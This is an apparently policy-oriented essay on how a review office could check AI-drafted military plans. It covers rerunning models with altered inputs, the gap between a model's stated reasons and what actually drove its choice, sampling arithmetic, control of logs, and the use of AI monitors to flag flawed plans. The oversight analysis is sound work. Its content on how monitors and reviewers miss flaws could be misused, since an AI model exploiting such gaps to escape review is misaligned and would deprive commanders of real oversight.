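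Suppose the software recommends the airfield nine times out of ten when given the original version. If it recommends the sea route every time when given the altered version, its choice depends on the runway's condition, and therefore on the old survey. If it still recommends the airfield nine times out of ten, it does not account for the runway's condition, which is a worse fault because it probably affects other plans too.

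The office then gives the original data to a different company's model, which also chooses the airfield. This agreement only weakly supports the choice, because both models used the same survey and different models often make the same mistakes. Disagreement would have been more useful, since it would have given the reviewers something to investigate.

One reviewer writes a one-page counter-case arguing that the floods have weakened the runway, that the airlift will take twelve days and that only the discarded sea route is fast enough. The office then adds what it actually believes, perhaps that there is a 30% chance the runway is unusable for heavy aircraft. The presenters of the Israeli counter-paper on Egypt also gave their own estimate when asked.

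Before the commander decides, a named planner must accept the objection or give written reasons for rejecting it. In this case, the staff might send an engineer to test the runway within a day and start loading ships in the meantime. The commander may still choose the airfield, but will know what the choice depends on.

### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

The office could ask the software why it chose the airfield. A language model would probably answer that the runway is strong and flying is fastest. But it produces this explanation as it does any other text, by generating words that fit the request, so the explanation may not match the process that led to the choice. The order to "prioritise speed" might have determined the choice without appearing in the answer.

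Maarachot illustrates the difference with an example from the researcher Jenna Burrell. People recognise a handwritten digit by its lines and loops, while a program may compare how dark each pixel is. Both can read a 7 correctly, but it would be false to explain the program's answer by saying that it saw a horizontal line and a diagonal one.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain an AI system's individual decisions in human terms, and relies on testing the system's overall performance. This is reasonable for software that sorts thousands of photographs, because its error rate soon becomes visible, but less reassuring for a military operation, which a commander launches only once.

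Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reviewers should read it because it may reveal a factual error, but even neat reasoning can omit something that influenced the result. Rerunning the model with one fact changed is a better test. Suppose the written reasoning lists the runway as the deciding factor. If changing the runway details in the record does not change the answer, the stated reason was wrong or at least incomplete. If the answer does change, the reason gains support but not proof, because the altered record may have affected the answer in some other way.

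Human planners also give reasons that differ from their motives. But reviewers can question them separately and ask their colleagues what happened in the planning meetings, and a commander can hold them responsible for a misleading answer.

### Six plans out of forty

This review might take several people most of a day, while software can draft dozens of plans in that time. Suppose an AI system drafts 40 plans a day, 4 of them flawed, and the office has a quicker version of the review that lets it read 6. If it picks them at random and catches 70% of the flaws it meets, the number of flawed plans it finds each day is, on average:

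6 × (4 ÷ 40) × 0.70 = 0.42

The office therefore finds one flawed plan every two or three days, while the software produces four flawed plans a day. On about 63% of days the office finds none. A commander who saw a week of clean reports might conclude that the plans were sound, even though the office had missed or never read most of the flawed ones.

Reviewing the inputs that all 40 plans share may uncover more flawed plans. Suppose that 3 of the 4 flawed plans rely on the same outdated runway survey. Checking the shared maps, databases and standing instructions takes as long as reading two plans and has a 60% chance of exposing such an error. Once the office finds the error, the staff correct every plan that relied on the survey. The table compares the average number of flawed plans found under three ways of spending the day.

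| What the office does | Three flaws share one source | All four flaws are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 6 plans and corrects each separately | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Reads 6 plans and traces each flaw to its source | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Checks the shared inputs, then reads 4 plans and traces their flaws | 2.1 | 0.28 |

When flaws share a source, tracing them back to it is enough to more than double the result. Checking the inputs first works even better, and a corrected survey stays correct the next day. If the flaws have nothing in common, the time spent on inputs is wasted. An office could learn which situation it is in by recording what caused each flaw.

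When the review office knows which plans matter, it should also read those rather than choose at random. If the commander seriously considers only three of the 40 plans, the office can read all three and catch 70% of their flaws. Random reading would catch about 10% of them, because most of the plans it covered would be ones nobody intended to use. The office would still need to sample the rejected plans occasionally, in case the software was discarding the best ones.

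### Who controls the evidence

The office's access depends first on who keeps the planning system's logs. If the planning staff keep them, they can delay a request, claim secrecy or hand over a tidy summary. To prevent this, the system could automatically send the office a copy that the planners cannot edit. This argument is an inference, but Israel's experience supports it. Before October 2023, the review department there had no authority to examine the unit where V. worked.

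A vendor can also refuse access. The UK Ministry of Defence advises considering access to data, algorithms and models in contracts, but accepts that intellectual property or security may prevent full visibility. In that case, it says, staff should find another way to understand the system. A review office could do so by rerunning the system with changed inputs. This requires a working copy of the system and the freedom to change its inputs, but not the vendor's code, so a contract that guarantees a test copy may be more useful than a long dispute over trade secrets.

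The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Reviewers need such a rule because they cannot reproduce a plan if the model has changed. But the rule gives them no right to inspect anything, and the government itself may change the model often to meet the 30-day target for adopting new models.

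A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 showed how depending on one supplier can weaken a customer. According to techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, the American military faced losing a system it used across its operations, and had no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate the system's behaviour. techUK is a trade body whose members could profit from more spending on evaluation, but the point is sound. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, which would at least make it easier to rerun a plan on a different model.

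Independence is harder to secure when one organisation both promotes AI and checks it. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the adoption of AI and also oversees its responsible use, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to an under secretary instead of directly to the deputy secretary. GAO also found staff shortages in responsible AI. A review office under this officer would have technical colleagues but would be criticising tools that its own superior had promoted. The board that removes barriers to AI might also treat a mandatory review as a barrier and suspend it, unless Congress had written the review into law.

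A military with such an office must decide who may halt a plan. The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to take an operational system out of use if its behaviour goes beyond acceptable bounds. That rule deals with faulty tools, but it helps little when a sound tool drafts one bad plan. A veto would make the office a second commander. A more limited power would let the office hold a non-urgent plan for a few hours unless the commander overrode it in writing. The commander would then see the objection, and there would be a record of any override.

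In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual American defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The person who decides under such a rule may still never hear the case against an AI-generated plan.

### When time is short

Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One team checking them around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams splitting the list about 14 minutes. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

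Gerber answers the complaint that red teams cause delay by saying that planners can check their work as they go, and that correcting a false assumption during an operation may take months. This is convincing for a plan that a staff revises over a year, but less so for a headquarters under missile attack, where even a good objection is useless if it arrives an hour late.

An office could do most of its work before such a crisis. It could check the shared databases every week, agree in advance which facts expire quickly, and have the software give a warning whenever it uses an old one. During the crisis, a reviewer might ask only which fact would ruin the plan if it were wrong, how old that fact is, and whether anyone can check it in the time left. Afterwards, the office could review a sample of the plans thoroughly and correct the inputs before the next day's plans. These suggestions are inference,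 and a service should test them in an exercise with errors planted in the data before relying on them.

### Who should do the reviewing

Human reviewers are less likely than an AI reviewer to repeat the AI planner's mistakes, and an enemy cannot corrupt them by corrupting the software. Colleagues may also take a person's objection more seriously than a machine's. But people cannot read 40 plans a day, and an office that used no AI could not do the reruns, which are the best test of the model's stated reasons.

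An AI-assisted office could have a second model read every plan and flag suspicious ones. If that model flagged 70% of the flawed plans and 10% of the sound ones, it would flag about six a day. People reading those six would find 1.8 flawed plans on average, more than four times as many as by reading plans at random.

The second model may miss the same flaws as the planner. If it flagged only 20% of the flawed plans, the office would find about 0.7 a day, still more than 0.42. But about 9% of the unflagged plans would be flawed, so the office should never describe them as cleared, and should keep reading some of them to measure how many flawed plans the model misses.

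Training every planner would avoid the bottleneck. If planners caught only 30% of the flawed plans they handled, they would find 1.2 a day, nearly three times as many as the office would find by reading plans at random. The UK Ministry of Defence already wants training to include unusual situations that push people and software to their limits, so that users learn when to distrust a system. But planners have a deadline and a commander waiting, and after months of good plans they may stop looking for errors. They would also find it hard to notice a belief that the whole headquarters shares.

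Treger proposes trusted reviewers for each unit, who would combine training with an office. They would do routine checks alongside the planners and pass doubtful cases to a small central team that could run its own tests. The reviewers would also need protection from the officers whose plans they question.
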